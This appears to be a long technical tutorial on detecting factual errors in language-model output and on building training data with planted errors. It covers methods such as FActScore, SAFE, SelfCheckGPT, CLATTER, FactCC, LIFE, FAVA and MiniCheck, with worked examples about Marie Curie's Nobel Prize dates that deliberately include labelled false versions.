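If a detector can label claims "uncertain", the measured error rate depends on how those claims are counted. Suppose a detector labels 80 claims true, 5 false and 15 uncertain. The error rate is 5% if the uncertain claims stay in the total, 5.9% if they are left out, and 20% if they count as errors.

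### Direct verdicts and chain of thought

The simplest method is to ask for the label alone. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, tested ChatGPT without examples on three tasks: judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, ranking summaries and rating their consistency. It generally did better than earlier automatic measures, but it favoured summaries whose wording was close to the source, reasoned falsely and misunderstood some instructions. Current models are far stronger, but the preference for similar wording shows that a model can rely on patterns associated with errors even without training as a detector. Such a model could miss the error in a summary that copies a sentence from the source and changes only the year.

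A chain-of-thought prompt includes a phrase such as "think step by step" and an instruction to give the verdict last. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change it. On the Curie passage, the model might write that her second prize came eight years after her first, calculate that the year was 1911, and then reject 1921.

### Splitting a text into claims: FActScore and SAFE

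A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single verdict doesn't show how many are wrong. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used way to count them. A model first splits the text into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each. It then checks each of them against a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The score for a text is:

> f = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

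For the Curie passage split into four facts, f is 0.75 if the source gives the right dates. A model's FActScore is its average f over all the prompts it answers.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. The second assumption is doubtful even for the Curie passage, where "she won a Physics prize" counts as much as the wrong year, and a misprinted page violates the third.

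FActScore measures precision but not recall. A model that wrote only "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" would get a perfect score, and refusals don't count toward the score.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a search engine instead of a fixed source:

1. A model splits the answer into separate facts.
2. It rewrites each one to make sense alone, so that "she won it in 1903" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903".
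3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes search queries for each remaining fact, reads the results and decides whether they support it.

SAFE's score, F1@K, also rewards an answer for its number of supported facts, up to a chosen number K. If K is 100, an answer with 50 supported facts and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its score is 0.67. An answer with 100 supported facts and 25 unsupported ones scores 0.89. FActScore would rank them in the opposite order, with scores of 1 and 0.8.

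The choice of search tool affects the count of errors more than the count of correct facts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with a search of Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but for unsupported facts the correlation was 0.82. The paper describes the effect on its results as very small, which is reasonable for ranking models but less reassuring for a detector, which has to find the unsupported facts.

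### Comparing repeated samples: SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) needs neither a document nor a search engine. The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it has stored but varies its answers when it makes them up. *SAC3* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a question at a low temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words less random, and keep the answer.
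2. Ask the same question several more times at a higher temperature.
3. Compare the first answer with the others. The score is close to 0 if they agree and close to 1 if they disagree.

Suppose a model first dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry to 1921, then answers 1911, 1911, 1921, 1911 and 1908 when sampled five more times. Four of the five samples disagree with the first answer, so a score that measures the fraction of disagreement would be 0.8. If all five samples had been 1921, the score would be 0 and the error would go undetected.

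SelfCheckGPT has five ways to compare answers, including a prompt to a language model and a classifier trained to recognise support and contradiction. The one that takes the least compute counts short sequences of words, called n-grams, to measure how probable the first answer's wording is, given the wording of the samples. Researchers still use it for comparison, as in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). Wording is a poor guide to meaning, because "in 1911" and "eight years after her first" share no words but give the same date, while "in 1911" and "in 1921" give different dates and differ by only one digit.

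The method works with any model that can be queried, even without access to its internals. But it measures only whether a model's answers are stable, so it can miss a common misconception that the model repeats every time. It is also poorly suited to text by an unknown writer, since the samples would only show what some other model would have written.

### Quoting evidence for each claim: CLATTER

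When a document is available, a single prompt can cover both the splitting and the checking. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, wrote instructions with three main steps:

1. Split the claim into smaller sub-claims.
2. For each sub-claim, quote the phrase in the document that supports or contradicts it. If there is no such phrase, label the sub-claim neutral.
3. Accept the whole claim only if the document supports every sub-claim.

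Suppose the document dates Curie's Chemistry prize to 1911. The model should quote that date, label the sub-claim that she won it in 1921 as contradicted, and reject the passage. If the document covers only her Physics prize, the model should label the sub-claim neutral and still reject the passage. FActScore would give the passage partial credit in both cases.

Eliav and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, four of them trained to reason. They drew 500 claims from each of three LLM-AggreFact datasets: ClaimVerify (answers from AI search engines), LFQA (long answers to questions) and TofuEval (summaries of interviews). Half the claims in each sample were supported, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. They used two prompts, and the plain one asked whether the document supported the claim without giving steps to follow. With both prompts, they also told the models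 without reasoning training to think step by step.

| Models and prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, plain | 70.9% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Reasoning models, CLATTER | 76.1% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Other models, plain | 69.3% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| Other models, CLATTER | 74.2% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 77.5% |

CLATTER raised the average by 3.8 points for the reasoning models and 1.9 points for the others. The improvement on ClaimVerify is the most convincing, because all eight models gained between 2.4 and 7 points. Some of the smaller changes elsewhere could be due to chance, since a score from 500 claims has a margin of error of almost four points.

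The advantage for reasoning models is also less certain than it looks, because it depends partly on two low scores with the plain prompt on TofuEval, 70.22% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 71.23% for DeepSeek-R1. Neither percentage is possible with 500 claims, so those runs must have covered a different number. Without these two comparisons, the average gain for reasoning models falls to 3.0 points.

Eliav and colleagues also tried prompting the model to write questions about the claim, answer them once from the claim and once from the document, and compare the answers. The reasoning models averaged 78.3% with this prompt, about halfway between the plain prompt and CLATTER. The fine-tuned checker MiniCheck averaged 60.7% on the same data. That score is far below the 77.4% that Godbole and Jia reported for MiniCheck-7B on their datasets, so the comparison isn't good evidence that prompting beats fine-tuning.

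Eliav and colleagues added instructions to the prompt one at a time to find out which ones helped, testing each version on 100 claims from each dataset. They averaged the scores over all eight models.

| Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 73.3% |
| Split it and use three labels | 75.0% |
| Split it, use three labels and quote evidence | 76.4% |

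Splitting alone didn't help on average, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on LFQA from 84% to 75%. Scores rose after the prompt also asked the model to separate contradicted claims from neutral ones and to quote its evidence, both of which require a closer reading of the document. The samples are small, but a manual check is consistent with this. Two of the researchers read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ on 40 claims. The models found the right passage, or correctly found that none existed, for about 70% of sub-claims with the plain prompt and at least 97% with CLATTER.

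Splitting a claim can also hide an error. In one of Eliav and colleagues' examples, the document mentions two people called Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a racewalker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. The claim is that the footballer won the medal. If it is split into "Ann Jansson is a former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal", the document supports both parts. The full CLATTER prompt therefore has an extra step in which the model checks combinations of facts. In the manual check, the models carried out this step but never found a contradiction of this kind.

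CLATTER costs more to run because it uses many more tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. It also checks only faithfulness to a source document. The gains may not carry over to checking facts from memory, because a model with no document to quote could invent quotations.

### When reasoning makes a wrong answer look certain

A detector that hasn't learned the date of Curie's second prize can still write a persuasive argument about it. It might mention that she worked on radium for decades and that the US president gave her a gram of it in 1921. Both facts are true, and they make a 1921 prize for her work on radium sound plausible. They don't establish the date, but the model may end up more confident than if it had answered directly. A long argument can therefore make it less likely to answer "uncertain", which would be correct here. Qiu and colleagues measured how much thinking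 and web search each help on the HALUCHECK benchmark.

Related evidence comes from models that answer questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong answers become harder to detect when the answering model reasons first. They began with multiple-choice tests, using the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as a sign of whether the answer was right. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% for guessing.

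| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Chain of thought | 97.7% | 77.4% |

The model made far fewer mistakes with a chain of thought, but its probabilities were less useful for detecting wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's higher confidence, including in its wrong answers. Part of the drop could also come from reasoning correcting the mistakes that the model was unsure about, which would leave the confident ones that were already hard to detect.

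Their main experiment combined four models, four datasets, three chain-of-thought prompts, eight detection methods and two ways of marking answers, giving 768 comparisons. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. The effect is real but uneven, and the count doesn't measure how far AUROC fell.

In one case, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film. With a chain-of-thought prompt, its output attributed the answer to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling did a little better. The right title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 1 of 20 samples for one method and 3 of 15 for another, which a detector could easily miss.

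Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on consistency are less affected than those that ask a model to assess itself. Their counts only partly support this. AUROC fell in 68 of 96 comparisons for the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a model, in 56 for the version that uses a classifier, and in 48 for EigenScore, which also compares samples. But the least affected method, for which AUROC fell in 41, doesn't compare samples. It uses the model's attention, a measure of which words the model draws on.

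These results concern reasoning by the model that wrote the answer, not by the detector. In CLATTER, the detector reasons about a fixed text, usually with better results. The study by Cheng and colleagues is therefore no argument against letting a detector reason, but it does suggest that a writing model's confidence is less useful for spotting errors after the model has reasoned. Giving the detector only the final answer is a sensible precaution, so that phrases like "based on reliable sources" can't influence it.

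### How OpenAI counts its models' factual errors

AI companies use prompted detectors, which they call graders, to measure how often their models are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a grader with web access that looked for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. The card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

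| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge extracted claims. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

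The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people judged or how many of those were wrong. The grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as incorrect. If people had found errors in the validation sample at similar rates, a program that called every claim correct would have agreed with them about 87% to 95% of the time. So either the validation sample contained many more errors than ordinary answers do, or the grader and the people often flagged different claims. The comparison between the four models is more trustworthy than the error rates because the same grader judged them all, but it could still be biased if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing.

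OpenAI used a different grader for prompts from two public tests, and the 75% doesn't apply to it. In this grader, which resembles SAFE, the model o3 lists the claims in an answer, checks them in batches of ten with up to three web searches per claim, and labels each one true, false or unsure. Under the published grading prompts, the grader shouldn't count an error if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original answer, which guards against mistakes in splitting the answer into claims. If the tested model had no web access, the grader must also ignore claims about what information is available online, even false ones. This avoids penalising a model for something it couldn't check, but it means the reported rate doesn't cover every false statement.

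Later system cards describe tests with harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a grader with web access that checks answers to three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations with user-reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measures for conversations with user-reported errors: whether the new answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the reported one. The second check is probably easier for a grader, because the error to look for is already known. The hallucination sections of these two cards don't report how often the graders agreed with people.

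Results per claim and per answer can also differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to the newer model making more claims per answer. For example, if errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims that are each wrong 10% of the time has a 65% chance of containing an error. With 15 claims that are each wrong 7% of the time, the chance is 66%.

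Published rates can change for reasons that outsiders can't check. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of the GPT-6 Astra launch post. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the setup and the run. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in every version, but a change of a few points could double or halve a rate as low as Astra's. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about this test and didn't give the number of test items.

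## Making training text with planted errors

Supervised fine-tuning requires thousands of texts with every error labelled, and texts with natural errors are poorly suited to this. Qiu and colleagues planted the errors in the HALUCHECK benchmark because natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, differ from model to model, and cost a lot to label.

Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label each response and paid each of them $3.50 for about ten minutes' work. At that price, labelling the 35,074 passages in their training data would have cost about $245,000, whereas having language models plant the errors cost about $3,000. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to collect cheap labels from crowd workers but found that the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable.

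Planted errors need no annotator, because the edit that creates each one also provides its location, type and correction. But the detector may learn to recognise traces of the method used to plant the errors.

### Swapping names and numbers by rule

Kryściński and colleagues planted errors with simple programs to train a detector called FactCC. They took a random sentence from a news article and changed it using one of four rules. Suppose the sentence is the correct Curie passage, and the article also mentions her husband Pierre and her 1921 trip to the United States.

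| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap a name for another in the article | "Pierre Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911" |
| Swap a number or date for another in the article | "… and in Chemistry in 1921" |
| Swap a pronoun | No change, but "She won" would become "He won" |
| Negate an auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "had" | No change, because "won" has no auxiliary |

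For the correct half of the data, they left some sentences unchanged and paraphrased others by machine-translating them into another language and back. Without the paraphrases, any departure from the article's wording would have been a sign of an error. They also duplicated or deleted random words in both correct and incorrect sentences, which keeps clumsy wording from giving away the incorrect ones.

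The swaps are often crude. People, places and institutions were all in one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a detector can reject without the article. *GO FIGURE* (2020) replaced names only with others of the same type, and separated replacements found in the same document from those found elsewhere. Replacing Marie Curie with Henri Becquerel, who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with her, is harder to detect than replacing her with Lionel Messi, because Becquerel's name probably appears in the article too.

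Kryściński and colleagues made 1,003,355 examples this way and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on them. They tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 sentences that summarisation models had written and the researchers had labelled themselves. FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%, while BERT trained on FEVER's human-written claims scored 52%, barely above guessing. Crude planted errors can therefore teach a model to find natural ones, at least when the two are similar. Summarisation models in 2019 mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and the rules imitate these errors. FactCC's mistakes mostly involved violations of common sense, which are hard to write as rules. Tang and colleagues argue that newer models make new kinds of errors, so training on a fixed list of types may not carry over to them.

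The rules also record which words they changed, as *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) points out, so they provide span labels without extra annotation. Kryściński and colleagues used these labels to train a second version of FactCC that highlights the suspect words. People who checked summaries with the highlights took 178 seconds on average, compared with 225 without them.

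### Training a model to write errors

A fixed rule makes the same kind of change every time. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors*, trained a model to write the errors instead. Their method, LIFE, has three steps:

1. Take a false claim from FEVER, such as "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC", and hide the words that don't appear in the evidence.
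2. Train a model to restore the false claim from the remaining words and the evidence. The evidence gives the correct facts, so the model has to learn to contradict it.
3. Take a true claim, hide 30% of its words at random and let the trained model fill the gaps.

The model changed the true claim that the war ended in 201 BC to "began in 201 BC", "ended in 218 BC" and "ended in 201 AD". In the Curie passage, it might replace a hidden "1911" with "1921" or a hidden "won" with "declined".

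When He and colleagues hid random words during training, the error often stayed visible, so the model only had to complete a sentence that was already false. However, random hiding worked better for corrupting true claims because it produced more varied errors.

Two filters remove bad output. The first divides the number of single-character changes between the two versions by the length of the true claim. Changing 1911 to 1921 in a 76-character claim, for example, gives 0.01. The filter discards anything above 0.3, on the assumption that a very different sentence is about something else. The second is a classifier trained on FEVER, which discards a claim if it assigns the label "not enough information" a probability above 0.2.

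Neither filter removes a claim that is still true, such as "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize." This does little harm in LIFE, which trains a model to correct claims, but someone who used the same pairs to train a detector would label some true sentences as false.

He and colleagues scored the corrections with SARI, which rates from 0 to 100 how well the model kept, deleted and added the right words. LIFE scored 65.6, compared with 58.4 for ChatGPT given eight examples and 74.2 for the same small model trained on human-written pairs. LIFE's score peaked at about 4,000 planted errors, while the model trained on human-written pairs kept improving up to the full training set. He and colleagues suspect that noise in the planted data caused the early peak. The error-writing model may instead produce too narrow a range of errors for the model to learn much more after 4,000 examples.

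### Asking a model for one type of error at a time

An instruction-tuned model can plant errors without any training. Mishra and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to make training data for FAVA, a detector that marks errors, names their types and corrects them. They proceeded as follows:

1. ChatGPT rewrote Wikipedia passages in random genres, such as a news report, a speech or a text message. It also wrote 5,000 questions and answers based on such passages.
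2. The models inserted errors one type at a time, following a few examples, and tagged each change. ChatGPT handled the easier types, while GPT-4 wrote the inventions and the unverifiable statements.
3. A program removed the tags to produce the corrupted text. The tagged version with corrections became the output that FAVA had to learn.
4. A search tool added four related Wikipedia paragraphs to the original one, in random order, so that FAVA would learn to pick out the relevant evidence.

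Applied to the Curie passage, the six error types could look like this:

| Type | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity | She won the Chemistry prize in 1921 |
| Wrong relation | She declined the Chemistry prize in 1911 |
| Contradictory sentence | She never won a prize for chemistry |
| Invention | She also won the Radium Crown of Warsaw |
| Subjective statement | She was the greatest scientist who ever lived |
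| Unverifiable statement | She celebrated with a quiet cup of tea |

In early trials, ChatGPT mixed up the error types when the prompt asked for several at once. A later check of 50 passages supports inserting them separately. People gave each passage 0, 1 or 2 points for following the definitions and for being realistic, where 2 meant that all its errors met the standard. Errors inserted one by one averaged 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for being realistic, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for errors inserted all at once. Even the better method evidently left many passages with some unrealistic errors.

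Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-Chat 7B on the data and tested it on natural errors in three models' answers. The table gives their 2024 results for detecting whether a sentence contained an error.

| Writer of the text | ChatGPT with retrieval | GPT-4 without retrieval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | F1 64.8 | F1 60.8 | F1 79.6 |
| Llama2-Chat 70B | F1 72.8 | F1 74.2 | F1 80.3 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | F1 70.4 | F1 72.1 | F1 79.9 |

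A small model trained on planted errors thus beat much larger prompted models at detecting errors that occurred naturally. But FAVA uses five retrieved documents, and GPT-4 had none because of the cost, so FAVA's lead over GPT-4 reflects both its training and the extra evidence. ChatGPT with retrieval is a fairer comparison, though it is a weaker model than GPT-4. When the detectors also had to name the type of error, GPT-4 did better than FAVA on text by Llama2-Chat 7B, with an overall F1 of 47.3 against 39.6. In a separate check of 50 outputs, people judged 55.7% of FAVA's detections correct, compared with 23.9% for ChatGPT with retrieval.

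### Building documents that require several facts

FactCC, LIFE and FAVA all change the text the detector judges. Tang and colleagues mostly changed the source document instead. They wanted to train their small checker, MiniCheck, on claims that contain several facts, each depending on several sentences in the document.

Their first route starts with a human-written claim. With the Curie passage, it would go like this:

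1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, one for each prize.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the second prize, these could be "The 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded the discovery of radium and polonium" and "Marie Curie alone received the prize for that discovery".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. Another GPT-4 prompt checks that the affected fact no longer follows from what remains.
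5. A program pairs each document with the whole claim and with each of its parts.

| Document | Physics prize in 1903 | Chemistry prize in 1911 | Both prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| One Physics sentence missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| One Chemistry sentence missing | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Each claim appears with both labels, so a detector can't reach the right verdict from the claim's wording alone. But it could still do slightly better than chance by rejecting long claims, because two of the three documents fail to support the combined claim, while only one fails to support each single claim.

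The second route starts with a real news article, because documents written by GPT-4 differ from real ones. A program cuts the article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then removes one sentence at a time from each part, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining sentences still support each fact in the summary. GPT-4 also compares each summary with the other two parts of the article, which may support it indirectly.

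Tang and colleagues made 14,000 examples from about 400 claims and 300 articles, and added 21,000 from ANLI. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the combined set. In 2024, the model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier small checker. Running it on the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, versus $107 for GPT-4.

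| Training data | Fixed cut-off | Cut-off tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI and both kinds of constructed examples | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| ANLI only | 59.9% | 69.1% |

The checker outputs a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a verdict. When Tang and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each dataset, the model trained with the constructed examples beat the ANLI-only model by 6 points, down from 14.8. More than half of the original gap came from better placement of the cut-off, which is useful in practice but has little to do with combining facts. The ANLI-only model also saw fewer examples, so some of the remaining 6 points could come from the amount of data.

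Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4 to write supporting and unsupporting documents directly, or to insert errors into summaries, without the intermediate steps. Models trained on this data did badly on held-out examples from the full procedure, and one scored below chance. Models do learn something from the full procedure's data that they don't learn from the simpler data, but a test built by the full procedure favours models trained on it.

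### Corrupting one reasoning step, then learning from false claims

*CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants errors in the reasoning behind a claim. A model first turns a true claim into a short program of questions, checks and conclusions. For the Curie passage, the program would check each prize separately and then conclude that both facts hold. The model then corrupts one step and rewrites the program as a sentence. Corrupting the second check could change 1911 to 1921. Corrupting the conclusion replaces the person that both facts share, which makes both false, as in "Lise Meitner won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911".

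Like LIFE, CECoR trains a model to correct claims, starting with supervised fine-tuning on the planted errors. Reinforcement learning follows, on false claims that have no written correction. The model proposes one, and GPT-4o mini scores it:

> Reward = agreement with the evidence + similarity to the original claim + fluency

These false claims come from fact-checking datasets. Zhu and colleagues describe them as naturally occurring, but many false claims in such datasets are not natural errors. FEVER's annotators, for example, altered true claims to make them false.

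Three models judged the corrections on Hover, with scores from 0 to 1. The trained model was Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters.

| Judge | Planted errors only | After reinforcement learning | GPT-4o mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Scores from all three judges improved, but by far the most from GPT-4o mini, which had also supplied the training rewards. For a smaller version with 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.34 to 0.62, while Gemini's fell from 0.60 to 0.58. Some of the training evidently taught the models to produce what GPT-4o mini scores highly. The test is also similar to the training data, since Zhu and colleagues made the Hover test errors with their own corruption method.

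### Checking the planted errors

An edit doesn't always make a statement false. If the Curie passage mentioned only the Physics prize, replacing Marie with Pierre would leave it true, because they shared that prize. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep a corrupted claim only if it contradicts the evidence. Tang and colleagues run such checks on a few short sentences at a time, because GPT-4 makes more mistakes on whole documents. An automatic check also discards the errors that the checking model can't recognise. Those may be the ones a detector most needs to train on, so people should read a sample of the rejected texts as well as the accepted ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal human check of their labels.

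The corrupted text should also read as well as the original. One of FactCC's pronoun swaps turned "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife" in a news report. A detector trained on such sentences learns to spot odd phrasing, which won't help with a fluent error. Zhu and colleagues discard sentences to which a language model assigns a low probability. They also check that the claim has a reasonable length, differs from the original and still needs at least two reasoning steps. Without these filters, GPT-4o mini's score for the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.34 to 0.25 before reinforcement learning, while its score for another small model fell only from 0.43 to 0.41.

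Mistakes in the supposedly correct text are easier to overlook. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* notes that this line of work treats reference summaries as factual. If one of them contains a mistake, the detector learns to accept it. FAVA's data has a related problem. ChatGPT rewrote a passage about a family of fungi as a brochure that calls them "a wonder to behold". FAVA is supposed to mark subjective statements like this as errors, but this one appears in the text that counts as correct.

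The errors should also vary in difficulty. All of these are wrong about Curie:

| Corrupted passage | What a detector needs to reject it |
|---|---|
| Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1867 | The knowledge that there were no Nobel Prizes in 1867 |
| Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1921 | The date of the Chemistry prize |
| Physics in 1911 and Chemistry in 1903 | Both dates, and which prize each belongs to |

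If most planted years were like 1867, a detector could do well in training without learning any dates. The last version is hard for a different reason when the detector has a document to check against, because every word in the passage also appears in the document. Using several methods helps. The fact-checker InFi-Check combines nine construction strategies, and other researchers model word replacements on published newspaper corrections.

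FAVA's training data contains the six error types in similar proportions, from 14% to 21% each, whereas wrong entities made up 48% of the natural errors that Mishra and colleagues labelled. An even mix gives a detector practice on rare types, but can also lead it to predict them too often.

### The claim-only test

The claim-only test is used to find patterns across thousands of planted errors that someone could miss even after reading every one. The test trains a classifier on the claims and labels without the documents. If the labels depend on the documents, this classifier should do no better than guessing.

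On FEVER, Schuster and colleagues got about 62% of the labels right this way with BERT, far above chance. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the test with a newer model, RoBERTa. With the claims labelled "not enough information" removed, RoBERTa got 79% of the labels right from the claims alone and 92% with the evidence.

To find the cause, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by how strongly they indicated a label:

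> LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

LMI stands for local mutual information. p(w, l) is the number of times the word pair w occurs in claims with the label l, divided by the total number of word pairs. The fraction divides the label's share of the occurrences of w by its share of all word pairs. Suppose half of all word pairs are in false claims, and "in 1921" occurs 60 times among 100,000 pairs, 54 of them in false claims. Its LMI is 0.00054 × log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.0003. A pair that occurs only twice, both times in false claims, has an LMI of about 0.00001. The formula therefore ranks frequent cues, which affect many verdicts, above rare ones.

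The phrase "did not" topped FEVER's list for false claims, and 83% of its occurrences were in claims labelled false. "Yet to" and "refused to" were similar. Annotators had often made a true claim false by negating it. LIFE learned to write errors from FEVER's false claims, so its errors may well often be negations too.

A claim-only classifier could also succeed by using facts learned from other text. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large amount of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the claim-only result came from patterns in FEVER itself.

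They then built a test without those cues, by writing a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair. For the Curie passage, the four combinations would be:

| Claim | Evidence gives 1911 | Evidence gives 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry prize in 1911 | Supported | Refuted |
| Chemistry prize in 1921 | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once labelled true and once labelled false, so a classifier that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the pairs right. BERT, trained on FEVER with the evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's own true and false claims but only 58.3% on the new pairs. It had mostly learned to recognise false claims by their wording.

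HaluEval has a similar problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) scored answers only by how closely their wording matched the reference answer. This separated HaluEval's right and wrong answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but did no better than chance on answers that models had written freely. Although the method uses the reference answer and so is not a true claim-only test, the result shows that a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a model can detect factual errors.

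Anyone with a new set of planted errors can run the test in an afternoon:

1. **Split the data by source.** Keep all versions of a passage on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can memorise the original and recognise the altered copy.
2. **Remove the documents** and train a small classifier on the remaining text and its labels.
3. **Compare it with guessing.** With 1,000 test items and two equally common labels, chance alone can produce anything from about 47% to 53%. A score of 60% means that the text gives away some of the labels.
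4. **Rule out stored facts.** Repeat the test with a classifier that has had no earlier training. This step is essential for detectors that work from memory, because the text is all they ever see and a model that knows the facts should beat chance.
5. **List the strongest cues** with the LMI formula, and check simple features such as length.
6. **Change the construction and test again.** Pair each claim with documents that support and contradict it, as in the Curie table, or have the same model rewrite the correct and the corrupted texts.

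If the data can no longer be changed, a different training method can reduce the model's reliance on cues. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to examples that go against a cue, such as true claims with "did not". BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while accuracy on FEVER fell slightly. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained a claim-only model alongside the main one, so that the main model learned less from claims whose wording alone revealed the label. This added 9.8 points on the new pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a weak model, which works even when the cue is unknown, and gained about 5 points. The best of these models still got only 66% of the new pairs right, so repairing the data is worth the effort.

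## Fine-tuning a detector on planted errors

Developers with a set of planted errors must still decide how much the detector should learn to output, from a yes or no to a full explanation.

### Classification, tagging or a written verdict

The corrupted Curie passage can be a training example in several formats:

```
Input: Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in
Chemistry in 1921.

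Classification head:       1
Token tagging:             Marie 0, Curie 0, won 0, ... in 0, 1921 1
Generated verdict:         {"error": true}
Verdict and correction:    {"error": true, "wrong": "1921",
                            "correct": "1911"}
Explanation and verdict:   {"reason": "Curie won the Chemistry prize
                            in 1911.", "error": true}
```

For the correct passage, the first three outputs would be 0, a row of zeros and "false".

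A classification head is a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one number, the probability p that the text contains an error. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

> L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

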